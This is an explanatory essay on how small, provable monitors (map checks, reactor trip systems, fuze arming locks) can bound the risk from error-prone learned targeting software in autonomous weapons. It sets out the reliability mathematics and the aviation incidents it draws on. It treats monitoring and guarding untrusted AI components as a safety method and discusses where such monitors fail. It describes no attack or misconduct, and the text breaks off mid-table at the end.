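# Simple verifiable safety monitors in autonomous weapons

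## Why the safety claim moves from the targeting software to a monitor

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Some newer ones use software that learned to recognise targets from examples, and such software makes mistakes that its developers can neither list in advance nor rule out. One proposal, taken from older safety engineering, is to leave the complicated software as it is, assume that it will sometimes be wrong, and add a small separate device that checks a single condition before the weapon may fire. The safety argument then rests on the device. Its strength depends on how well the device works and on how many lethal mistakes would violate the condition.

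### Autonomous weapons and learned targeting

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), generally known as Directive 3000.09, contains a much-quoted definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." The policy dates from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 version drops the word "human" before "operator", though the directive's glossary still defines an operator as a person. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of June 2026, but no new text appears to have come out by early December.

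Under the Directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if a person has picked the individual target, or a discrete group such as a particular formation of tanks, even if the weapon handles tracking, timing and homing itself. "Any tank of this model" is too broad to be a discrete group, so a weapon sent to find and attack such tanks is autonomous. A weapon that a person watches and can interrupt is also autonomous, because it can attack without waiting for that person's approval.

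Autonomy in this sense does not require machine learning. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article from July 2026, gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s. A working radar emits a strong signal, so an engineer can specify by hand what the weapon should look for. A lorry full of soldiers emits no comparable signal. To find it in a camera image, developers use a learned model, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running through examples until the program's answers are mostly right. Nobody writes the rule for what a military lorry looks like, because training encodes it somewhere in the weights.

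The same article describes Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area for a target and then flies into it). The V2U can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. Learned targeting software can also run somewhere other than the drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank paper, extends the idea of an autonomous weapon to the software behind it, which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike.

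The mistake to fear is a wrong engagement, meaning an attack on a person or object that the commander did not intend or that the law forbids. The Directive's term, "unintended engagement", means roughly the same thing. The Directive calls for reducing such engagements to "acceptable levels" but gives no number.

### What failure-free testing can establish

Testing alone cannot show that errors are rare enough when the acceptable failure rate is very low, as *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the best available prediction is that it has about an even chance of running another n hours without failing.

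A short calculation gives the same figure if we treat every value of the unknown failure rate λ as equally plausible before the test. A system with rate λ survives n hours with probability e^(−λn), so a test of n hours without a failure counts against high values of λ much more than low ones. Averaging over the updated distribution of λ gives a probability of n/(n + t) that the system survives a further t hours. That probability is one half when t equals n, and one in eleven when t is ten times n.

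Commercial aviation shows how much testing a demanding safety target would require. Regulators expect an aircraft type to have no catastrophic failure in its whole working life, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. That means no more than about one such failure in a billion hours. Supporting this figure by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies of the system running in parallel, it would take more than a century.

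A munition arguably needs a less strict standard than an airliner, but the same arithmetic applies per engagement as well as per hour, and successful trials still give limited assurance. A weapon that makes no wrong engagement in 1,000 realistic trials has roughly an even chance of making none in the next 1,000, and about a 9 per cent chance of making none in the next 10,000.

Even the 1,000 trials would be hard to obtain. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the calculation holds only if testers draw the trials at random from the true mix of situations the system will meet, reproduce those situations faithfully, and judge every outcome correctly. In war, the enemy partly determines that mix. The Directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure and sensibly calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries", but an adversary who adapts after the tests can make the real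 mix differ from the one the testers sampled.

Retraining adds a further difficulty because a retrained model is, strictly speaking, a new system, and its count of failure-free hours starts again at zero. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, note that militaries have good reason to retrain a fielded model on fresh data from the theatre, and that small changes to the data can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. Testing one version can take longer than building the next. The Directive requires new tests after a change, to confirm that critical safety features still work, but it also requires evidence that the algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data."

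Yet regulators certify aircraft to the one-in-a-billion standard without first flying them for 115,000 years. They can do this because the n/(n + t) estimate applies only when nobody knows anything else about the system, and aircraft engineers know a great deal. They examine the design and construction of the critical parts closely enough to become confident that few or no faults remain, and this confidence changes what they can conclude from a test. Bloomfield and Rushby report that if engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, n clean hours make another 10n clean hours likely. A system without faults survives any number of hours, so the probability of a clean future never drops below 95 per cent, however far ahead one looks, whereas n/(n + t) falls towards zero as t grows.

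This argument is hard to apply to a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible at present, because training shapes the model's behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples and leaves the result opaque. The argument also depends on believing that the system has no faults, which a single observed fault disproves, and models that recognise objects in difficult images usually make some errors in their own trials.

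Other researchers try to assure the model itself through careful training, fine-tuning and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in that work and expect many systems to need some of it. They prefer to claim as little as possible for the learned part and to get assurance from simpler parts that monitor it.

### A drone, a model and a map

Suppose a drone carries a camera and a learned model that uses the camera images to propose coordinates to attack. Before the drone can release its weapon, a second program compares those coordinates with a stored map on which the commander's staff has drawn the permitted area. The program lets the attack proceed if the coordinates lie inside that area and blocks the release if they lie outside it.

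The model is the complex channel, the part of a system that does the main job and that engineers presume to contain faults. The second program is the monitor, a separate and simpler part that checks one property and can veto, stop or take over from the complex channel. Here the monitor checks that the aim point lies inside the permitted area. This map check is an obvious candidate for a monitor because the Directive already requires weapons to keep to the area and time that their commanders intend.

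The check needs only a short program, perhaps twenty lines. One standard method draws a straight line from the aim point to somewhere beyond the map and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary of the area. If the count is odd, the point is inside. A reviewer can work through every kind of case, including the tricky ones where the line passes exactly through a corner.

Those twenty lines don't depend on recognising what the camera saw, which is a considerable advantage that guards for physical systems often lack. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car, where a guard against collisions has to perceive the other vehicles on the road and may need its own learned model to do so. In that case, the guard has the same problem it was supposed to solve. The map check needs only a position and a boundary, but it contains no information about who or what is at that position.

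When the monitor blocks an attack, the drone holds fire. This is its safe state, a condition the system can enter without causing serious harm. Reactors have a fairly clear safe state, which is to shut down, but a weapon's safe state depends on the mission. A drone searching for vehicles can usually hold fire and at worst miss a chance to attack. If a ship's defensive gun holds fire while a missile approaches, the crew may die. A munition already in its final dive cannot wait, so it has to be steered somewhere harmless.

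The monitor can fail in two ways. A missed intervention, which engineers also call a Type 1 failure or a failure of omission, occurs when the aim point lies outside the permitted area and the monitor doesn't block the attack. A needless intervention, a Type 2 failure or failure of commission, occurs when the monitor blocks an attack whose aim point lies inside the area.

A missed intervention does harm only when the model has also proposed an attack outside the area, so the monitor and the model must both fail on the same occasion. This offers hope of a strong safety claim, because under certain conditions the product of two probabilities bounds the risk of both failing together. A needless intervention, however, requires no error by the model. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the general point with a fire-suppression system, which reduces the danger of fire but introduces new hazards through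 its own failures. Designers also cannot eliminate missed interventions by making the monitor veto everything, because the Directive states that reducing the risk of failure does not mean never engaging targets.

A wrong engagement can also happen when the monitor works correctly. If the model mistakes a family's truck for a military one and the truck is inside the permitted area, the aim point passes the monitor's check and the engagement goes ahead.

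### Reliable, correct and perfect

Someone who vouches for a monitor might mean that it is reliable, correct or perfect, and each claim needs different evidence.

A reliable monitor rarely fails. The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Reliability is a matter of degree, and tests provide direct evidence of it, within the limits already described.

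A correct monitor meets its detailed specification. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the specification from the requirements, which state what the system must achieve in the world. A program can in principle be checked against its specification with complete accuracy, for instance by mathematical proof, but the specification may be mistaken. For example, it might assume that the map and the drone's navigation system use the same reference grid when their grids actually differ by a hundred metres. The program could then follow its specification exactly and still pass aim points outside the permitted area.

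A perfect monitor will never fail on its monitored property, however long it runs, but it can still violate other parts of its specification. If the specification also requires a log entry within a tenth of a second of each veto, and the entry arrives late, the monitor is incorrect but may still be perfect, because no bad aim point gets through. Perfection also applies only to the design. Circuits wear out, and engineers deal with that separately, mostly by building in spares.

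A monitor is either perfect or not, and no test can show that it is, so people can only have better or worse grounds for believing it is perfect. They express their remaining doubt as a probability of imperfection, which is the probability that the monitor contains at least one fault that would make it fail on some occasion. If this probability is one in a thousand, then among a thousand monitors with equally good evidence behind them, about one should contain such a fault and the others should never fail. The figure does not mean that a monitor will fail once in every thousand uses.

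Only a very simple device can plausibly have a small probability of containing any fault. Complexity causes faults and, as Bloomfield and Rushby add, makes existing ones harder to find, so engineers separate the critical parts of a system from the rest and keep them small. A twenty-line map check is a serious candidate, but a single mistake rules out the learned model because it shows that the model has a fault.

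But even a small check can fail if it relies on a false assumption about its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the engineering effort, and the mismatched grids are a fault of this kind. An argument for perfection that covers the twenty lines but not the map and the position signal leaves out the harder part.

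These questions are useful for assessing any particular monitor. What does it check, and what sensor or data does it need? What happens to the weapon when the monitor intervenes, and is that state safe in the circumstances? What reason is there to believe that the monitor will never fail? Which wrong engagements would satisfy the condition it checks, and so go ahead even when it works as designed?

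## The Sizewell B reactor and the mathematics of a possibly perfect channel

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) trace their probability argument for a simple monitor to Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. One of them helped to assess its protection system in the early 1990s.

### Two ways to shut down a reactor

A protection system takes readings such as temperature, pressure and flow rate, and shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when the plant leaves safe operation. Sizewell B has two such systems. The Primary Protection System runs on software. It also tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts so that it is nearly always available, and these extra functions bring it to about 100,000 lines of code. The Secondary Protection System is hard-wired, needs no software to work, and does much less. Either system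 can trip the reactor alone, so the protection fails only if both fail on the same occasion.

Engineers call such an occasion a demand. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) treat everything from the moment the plant leaves safe operation until shutdown as a single demand. They suppose a reactor might have about two demands a year, or 100 in a 50-year working life. A channel's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand.

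Nobody thought it plausible to claim that 100,000 lines of code were free of faults, so the target for the primary system was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was so simple that a claim of no design faults at all might have been possible. Littlewood and Rushby expected that a regulator might accept high confidence in such a claim but not certainty, which suggested attaching a probability to it. They then needed a way to combine a failure rate for one channel with a doubt about the other. (They leave out component failures, which engineers understand better and which are small by comparison.)

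This argument is easier to make for a reactor than for a weapon, because a reactor's protection channels work from physical measurements and don't have to recognise anything, and a tripped reactor is usually safe. But Bloomfield and Rushby describe emergency shutdowns as disruptive and expensive, which is why nuclear plants usually have an intermediate system meant to bring the plant back within limits while it keeps running.

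### Why two failure rates do not multiply

Suppose that both channels were complex and that each failed on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying the two figures gives a joint failure rate of one demand in a million, but this is correct only if the failures are independent. Experiments in the 1980s and 1990s, in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, showed that independence cannot be assumed.

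Some demands are harder than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 per cent of demands are hard, that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and that neither fails on an easy one. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, and both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 10,000. Multiplying the two channels' overall failure rates would give one in a million, which is too optimistic by a factor of 100, even though neither team copied from the other and the channels fail independently on any given hard demand.

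The general formula, which Littlewood and Rushby take from earlier work by Littlewood and Douglas Miller, is

P(both fail) = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB).

Here pfdA and pfdB are the two channels' probabilities of failure on demand. θA is the difficulty of a demand for channel A, meaning the probability that a program developed for that channel would fail on it, and θB is the same for channel B. The covariance measures how much the two difficulties rise and fall together. In the invented example it is about 10^-4, roughly 100 times the product of 10^-6. For a real system, the covariance is unknown and very hard to estimate.

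Zhao and colleagues have seen people try to get round this by arguing that their figure for each channel is already pessimistic, so the product must be pessimistic too. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can compare the amount of pessimism in the two figures with the amount of dependence between the failures, and they call the assumption of independence potentially "dangerously optimistic". A second channel can still be useful. Airbus flight-control systems that use diverse software had apparently flown for decades without a critical failure. But an assessor can't say in advance how much the diversity will reduce the chance of failure.

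### The bound pA × pB

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by describing the simple channel differently. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. For now, we assume both numbers are known.

On any demand A either fails or succeeds, and B is either perfect or imperfect, which makes four combinations. If A succeeds, it trips the reactor whatever B does. If B is perfect, B trips the reactor whatever A does. The whole system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect:

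P(system fails) = P(system fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect).

Next comes a deliberately harsh assumption. Littlewood and Rushby suppose that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so that it is no help at all. The conditional probability on the right then becomes 1, and the equation turns into an upper bound:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

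The right-hand side can be written as

P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).

The independence step replaces the conditional probability in this product with plain pA. Whether B contains a fault was settled when engineers designed and built it, and the answer is the same for every demand. Learning that B has a fault somewhere therefore tells us nothing about whether today's demand is one that defeats A. This gives the result:

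P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

The same step would be invalid for two complex channels. If we learn that B has failed on today's demand, we have some reason to think that the demand is hard, and so that A may fail too.

Zhao and colleagues explain the independence with two urns. One holds every demand the plant could meet, with black balls for those that A gets wrong. The other holds every version of B that a comparable team could have produced with the same methods, with black balls for the faulty versions. Building the system means drawing a ball from the urn of versions, running it means drawing from the urn of demands, and neither draw affects the other. In this model, pB is the proportion of black balls among the possible versions of B, although nobody could build enough versions to count them.

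The step depends on how engineers made the complex channel. If they trained it with the monitor in place, it could learn to fail precisely where the monitor has a fault, and the draws would no longer be separate.

The derivation also requires the channel to be perfect, not just correct, because a correct channel can still fail if its specification is wrong. A proof of correctness is only evidence of perfection, but it can justify a smaller pB.

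Littlewood and Rushby assume that a fault in B makes it fail whenever it is needed, though a fault might matter on only one demand in 10,000. This makes the bound pessimistic, perhaps very much so, but they accept that because it spares them from estimating a covariance.

### What assessors do not know

Nobody knows pA or pB. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish uncertainty in the world (aleatory) from uncertainty about the world (epistemic). The outcome of a coin toss is uncertain even to someone who knows the coin is fair, so that uncertainty is aleatory. Uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic, and repeated tosses can reduce it. The bound pA × pB deals with the aleatory uncertainty, but the assessors' epistemic uncertainty about the two numbers remains and reintroduces dependence.

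If assessors see A fail in testing and begin to wonder whether the developers understood the reactor properly, they will raise their estimate of pA. They may well raise their estimate of pB too, since the people who built B worked from the same understanding. In an invented example, an assessor gives even odds to a good scenario, with pA = 10^-4 and pB = 10^-3, and a bad one, with pA = 10^-2 and pB = 10^-1. Multiplying the average pA by the average pB gives about 2.5 × 10^-4. The correct figure is the average of the products, which is about 5 × 10^-4, twice as much.

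In principle assessors could write down a full joint distribution for pA and pB and average the product over it. Few people can do this. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that assessors instead put all their worry about shared causes into one number, C, which is the probability that some fault common to both channels makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. In that event the bound on the system's failure probability is 1. With the remaining probability, 1 − C, no such fault exists, and the assessors' beliefs about the two channels can be treated as independent. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

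P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where the capital letters PA and PB stand for the assessors' average estimates of pA and pB when there is no shared fault. Since C has to be small for the system to be any use, C + PA × PB is a close approximation.

This works only if C absorbs all the dependence. Littlewood and Rushby argue that it can, because shared difficulty should not link an assessor's beliefs about a failure rate with beliefs about whether a design contains any fault. A machine-checked proof, for example, covers hard and easy demands alike. The remaining sources of dependence are shared equipment and shared misunderstanding, which C is meant to cover.

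Their worked example uses C = 10^-5, PA = 10^-3 and PB = 10^-2. The product PA × PB is 10^-5, so the total is about 2 × 10^-5, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of that comes from C, and better channels soon make little difference:

| PA | PB | PA × PB | Total with C = 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10^-2 | 10^-5 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| 10^-4 | 10^-4 | 10^-8 | 1.001 × 10^-5 |
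| 10^-3 | 0 | 0 | 10^-5 |

Reducing the product a thousandfold, from 10^-5 to 10^-8, only halves the total. Even a secondary system that was certainly perfect could not bring the total below 10^-5.

The value of C is partly a convention. Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could plausibly put the chance of a real common fault at 10^-7 for a system like this one, whose channels share almost nothing. They use 10^-5 because C also has to cover any leftover dependence between beliefs, and because British nuclear guidance recommends that nobody claim less than 10^-5 for common-cause faults. They suggest the result may mean that claims of extreme reliability deserve suspicion, or that a single number is too crude a way to handle two different worries.

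The figures for the channels are not equally well supported. Random testing can support a PA down to about 10^-4, if the tests reproduce real conditions. For PB, Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10^-2 and 10^-4 credible, given a careful specification, a formal proof, and tests with no failures. But they concede that nobody has experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection, so they "have little idea what values might be assessed in practice". A probability of one in 1,000 that a monitor contains a fault is therefore a considered opinion rather than a measurement.

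### Adding the doubts

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, a colleague at City University, found a way to do without C. For each channel, assessors state a claim and their confidence in it. If they are 95 per cent confident that pA is below 10^-4 and 90 per cent confident that pB is below 10^-4, they can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10^-8. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The rule holds no matter how the two beliefs depend on each other, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong can't exceed 15 per cent, the sum of the two doubts.

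The remaining 15 per cent can matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues consider a closely related case in which an assessor is 95 per cent confident that pA is below 10^-5 and 95 per cent confident that B's equivalent figure is below 10^-2, and says nothing more. The guaranteed bound on the average failure probability is then about 0.05, or one demand in 20, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow a 5 per cent chance that both claims are wrong together and the system fails every time. If the assessor is also certain that pA is no worse than 10^-3 and that B's figure is no worse than 10^-1, the bound drops to about 5 × 10^-6. Assessors therefore have to say something about how bad things could be if the main claims turned out to be false.

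### Channels that are nearly perfect

Failure-free tests are weak evidence that a channel is perfect, because a channel that fails once in a hundred million demands would almost certainly pass them too. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is at most ε, a number small enough that the channel is unlikely to fail during the system's life. For a reactor that meets 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of about 10^-4 gives a 99 per cent chance of no failure.

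If pB now stands for the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The product pA × pB arises as before. The added term covers the case in which B is quasi-perfect. B then fails on at most a fraction ε of demands, and the system fails only if B does. The bound doesn't count A's reliability in that case, because A and B might fail on the same hard demands. Setting ε to zero recovers the original bound. The choice of ε also limits how low the bound can go. If ε is 10^-4 and pB is small, the bound can't fall much below one failure in 10,000 demands, however reliable A is.

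In return, long failure-free testing supports a stronger claim. In one illustration, with ε at one in a million, Zhao and colleagues raise the number of failure-free demands from 100,000 to 10 million. The bound on the probability that B is imperfect stays at 76 per cent, but the bound on the probability that B is not quasi-perfect falls from 74 per cent to about 0.014 per cent. This lowers the bound on the system's failure probability to about one in a million. However, 10 million demands is far more than any reactor will meet, and realistic amounts of testing bring only a modest improvement. A reviewer objected that assessors who refuse to state full distributions, perhaps because of legal liability, would hardly be more willing to guess at a few points on them. Zhao and colleagues replied that the task is at least easier, and that an assessor who still can't do it should make no claim.

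*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) examines how much those guesses matter. The assessor states only the probability that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges, and the method searches every distribution that fits those statements for the one that gives the worst forecast. If the assessor instead assumes that all failure rates are equally likely before testing, as in the usual calculation of what testing can show, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99 per cent confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failures. With only the partial statements, the required number of failure-free demands rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000.

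As with aircraft, a belief that the software may be free of faults sets a lower bound on its predicted reliability as long as no failure occurs. But if the assessor has stated only the probability that the software is fault-free, a single failure reduces the guaranteed reliability to zero. The failure rules out perfection, and nothing the assessor has stated rules out a system that nearly always fails. Any defense of a monitor that relies only on its likely perfection has the same weakness.

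Salako and Muhammad's calculation also assumes that each demand succeeds or fails independently of the others. Salako and Zhao had earlier found that small departures from this assumption can change the results significantly. An autonomous weapon's attacks in a single battle are unlikely to be independent, because they share the same weather, terrain and enemy decoys.

### From a second channel to a monitor

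The two systems at Sizewell B do the same job, in the sense that either can trip the reactor. A monitor has a different relationship with the system it guards. The complex channel does all the work, continuously, and the monitor can only raise an alarm or block an action. Littlewood and Rushby adapt their bound to this arrangement by replacing failures per demand with failures over time. They also count both kinds of monitor error:

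risk per unit time ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2 × PB2).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c1, c2 | cost of a missed intervention and of a needless one |
| FA | rate at which the complex channel violates the safety property |
| PB1, PB2 | probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to missed and to needless interventions |
| FB2 | rate of needless interventions if the monitor is imperfect in that respect |
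| M1, M2 | rate of missed and of needless interventions from equipment that the monitor shares with the complex channel, such as sensors |

As with the reactor, a missed intervention requires the complex channel to go wrong and the monitor to be imperfect. A modest PB1 of 10^-3 cuts the corresponding risk by a factor of up to 1,000, until M1 becomes the larger part. M1 and M2 have the same role in the calculation as C, but they cover only shared mechanisms. Littlewood and Rushby think good design can make both terms small, because a monitor that checks a safety property differs so much from the system it guards that assessors can keep their beliefs about the two separate.

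FA doesn't appear in the part of the formula that deals with needless interventions, so the monitor must meet a stricter standard for these errors. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that PB2 might have to be as low as 10^-6 if false alarms have serious consequences. If testing showed FB2 to be about 10^-3, PB2 would only need to be about 10^-3. Among weapons, c2 is low for a searching drone and very high for a ship's gun facing an incoming missile.

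Aircraft engineers already build systems this way. According to Littlewood and Rushby, one industry guideline suggests that a system in the most critical class can consist of a monitor built to the highest standard and a main channel built to a lower one.

### Two aircraft and two badly chosen properties

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines lost power in Dutch airspace, about 11 hours after take-off. A few minutes later, another began to fail. There was fuel elsewhere in the aircraft, but it had stopped flowing into the tanks that fed those two engines. According to *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the pilots opened valves to let fuel cross between the tanks. The second engine recovered, and they landed at Amsterdam on three engines.

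Two computers controlled the fuel, one as master and one as a standby. The master's outputs had failed, so it could neither move fuel nor send warnings. It kept control anyway, possibly because the logic for comparing the two computers rated the standby as less healthy. An independent device measured the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning. The pilots never received that warning, because the flight warning computer ignored the device as long as at least one fuel computer appeared to be working.

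Littlewood and Rushby suggest a plausible reason for that rule. The fuel computers had more sensor data than the separate device, so ignoring the device would have prevented false alarms. If this is right, the designers spared the crew false alarms by making the backup depend on the health of the computers it was backing up, which gave both a shared cause of failure. Littlewood and Rushby would instead have monitored whether the fuel was properly distributed among the tanks. That check could have alerted the crew much earlier in the flight and would rarely have given a false alarm, so the designers would have been less tempted to suppress it.

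The other case is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went out of control near West Palm Beach, Florida, on 12 May 1997. The aircraft rolled steeply left and right and dropped more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously hurt. During the upset the main cockpit displays went blank, for "2 to 3 seconds" by the captain's estimate and "when the situation was at its gravest" according to the first officer. *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains why. The computers that drove the displays checked incoming data for unreliable values. If the aircraft's roll angle appeared to change by more than 40 degrees a second, they reset themselves and ran a self-test. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the computers reset even though the data were accurate.

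The check worked as its designers had specified, so formally verifying it against that specification would have revealed no fault. (Littlewood and Rushby place the reset in one of the aircraft's data buses and the NTSB places it in the display computers, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The designers wanted to detect faulty data, so they monitored for implausibly fast movement. Movement that fast almost always means bad data in normal flight, but it can be real in an upset, when pilots most need their instruments. The NTSB asked for a software change to prevent such resets during upsets, while Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a monitor was the right solution at all.

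Littlewood and Rushby use "fidelity" to mean how well a monitored property tracks the event that matters. They considered including it in their definition of perfection but decided against it. A property is a simplified model of something outside the machine, and it fits better on some occasions than on others, as the 40-degree limit did. Fidelity is therefore a matter of reliability. Proofs about the monitor's code cannot improve it, and a small PB1 or PB2 is of little use if fidelity is low.

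They recommend taking the monitored property from the safety case, the document that argues the whole system is safe, rather than from the software's requirements. Critical software usually meets its requirements, and the faults often lie in the requirements themselves. This advice is hard to follow for an autonomous weapon, because its safety case would have to argue that the weapon attacks only what the commander intended and the law allows, and no short program can check that. Checking the aim point's position is a substitute for checking that property.

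### Wrong engagements that pass the check

The published formula can be extended to show how much the stand-in costs. The extension that follows is original here and does not come from Littlewood and Rushby. Let w1 be the rate, per engagement, at which the targeting software proposes wrong engagements that violate the monitored property, such as attacks outside the permitted area. Let w2 be the rate at which it proposes wrong engagements that comply with the property. Write PB for the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to missed interventions, and M for the rate of wrong engagements that shared causes let through. Then

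risk of a wrong engagement ≤ w1 × PB + M + w2.

A proposal that violates the property gets past the monitor only if the monitor is imperfect or a shared cause makes it fail. The term w2 has no multiplier, because the monitor is not designed to block a wrong proposal that complies with the property.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software makes one wrong proposal in 1,000 engagements, and 40 per cent of those fall outside the permitted area, so that w1 = 4 × 10^-4 and w2 = 6 × 10^-4. Take PB = 10^-3 and M = 10^-6. The monitor cuts the risk of a wrong engagement outside the area from 4 × 10^-4 to 1.4 × 10^-6, nearly 300 times lower. The total risk falls only from 10^-3 to about 6 × 10^-4, which over 10,000 engagements means six wrong attacks instead of ten.

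| Case | w1 × PB | M | w2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | n/a | n/a | n/a | 1.0 × 10^-3 |
| Monitor as described | 4 × 10^-7 | 10^-6 | 6 × 10^-4 | 6.01 × 10^-4 |
| Monitor certainly perfect | 0 | 10^-6 | 6 × 10^-4 | 6.01 × 10^-4 |
| Monitor with PB = 0.1 | 4 × 10^-5 | 10^-6 | 6 × 10^-4 | 6.41 × 10^-4 |
| Monitor as described, w2 halved | 4 × 10^-7 | 10^-6 | 3 × 10^-4 | 3.01 × 10^-4 |

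Proving the monitor perfect makes no visible difference to the total. Even a monitor with a one-in-ten chance of containing a fault provides most of the available benefit. To reduce the total further, a developer would do better to improve the targeting software or find another property that some of the compliant errors violate.

A low PB is still desirable because all weapons with the same monitor share its design, including any faults. A PB of 0.1 means a 10 per cent chance that an entire fleet has a defective safeguard, and an average over engagements does not show this risk.

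M needs similar care. If an enemy falsifies the position signal that both the targeting software and the monitor rely on, both will be wrong until the interference ends. M could be negligible for months and then very high for an afternoon.

The split between w1 and w2 also depends on how the commander uses the weapon. Enlarging the permitted area turns some violations into compliant errors, which the monitor doesn't prevent. More wrong attacks then go ahead, even though neither the software nor the monitor is any worse.

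### Guards that have to recognise things

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want engineers to treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and have something outside them check or guard their behaviour while they run. They regard aligning opaque models as intractable and urge developers to "start engineering systems that Use AI Safely" instead. The arithmetic above partly supports this advice. A simple check reduces the errors it covers far more than any plausible improvement to the model would, but errors it doesn't cover still add to the total at the model's own rate, so developers of a weapon still need to work on the model.

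Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult without AI, "so the guard itself may use AI". Their longer 2024 report distinguishes guards that use learned components from guards that don't. An unmanned aircraft confined to a fixed block of airspace doesn't need learned components in its guard, because a conventional navigation system can tell whether the aircraft is inside. A self-driving car's guard usually does need them. If it relies on the same learned perception system that steers the car, it will also miss any pedestrian that the system misses. Giving the guard its own perception system helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby rate the resulting assurance as weak, and they would still put a simpler, conventionally engineered guard behind it.

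A position check on a weapon resembles the airspace guard. The compliant errors, w2, are mostly mistakes about who or what is at the aim point, and a monitor would have to examine the target to catch them. It would need a learned model to tell a family's truck from a military one, and nobody could claim that such a model might be perfect. The weapon would then have two complex channels, both likely to perform poorly on the same dark or cluttered images, and the risk of their failing together would again depend on an unknown covariance.

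## Fuzes, torpedoes and nuclear arming switches

Most munitions already carry a safety device between the complicated parts of the weapon and its explosive. The device responds to a physical condition, such as acceleration, air pressure or a coded electrical signal, and doesn't have to recognise anything. Weapons engineers make some of their strictest safety claims about these small devices.

### Two locks on a fuze

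The main charge of a warhead is hard to set off, so a detonator containing a more sensitive explosive has to start it. A knock, a fire or static electricity can set off the detonator by accident. A safety-and-arming device keeps an accidental blast from reaching the main charge. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a report from the US Navy's laboratory at China Lake, describes a basic mechanical design in which a solid barrier blocks the path between the detonator and the main charge. Moving the barrier aside arms the weapon.

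US rules require at least two independent safety features to hold the barrier in place. A different physical condition must release each one, and at least one condition must arise after the weapon has started to move. In one missile fuze, an electrical signal at launch withdraws one lock. The other withdraws only when a probe in the airstream measures enough pressure to indicate fast flight. A missile that rolls off a loading trolley should produce neither condition.

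This rule came from experience. *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing (Redington, 2024), reports that fuzes of the First World War era mostly relied on one safety mechanism and that their warheads were prone to go off by accident. The requirement for two separate conditions began with the fuzes of the Second World War.

A safety-and-arming device is a monitor in the sense used here. It checks that the weapon has been launched and has travelled a safe distance, and its safe state is a weapon that cannot explode. If it intervenes needlessly, the missile fails to arm and is wasted, and the target survives to shoot back. Fowler therefore expects the device to work at least 99.5 per cent of the time and almost never to arm early.

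The US standard for fuze safety is MIL-STD-1316. Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026), in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, list the revision of August 2017 as the latest published version and report that work on its successor has begun. Redington gives the failure rates it allows for munitions fired from a tube:

| Phase | Arming too early | Exploding too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
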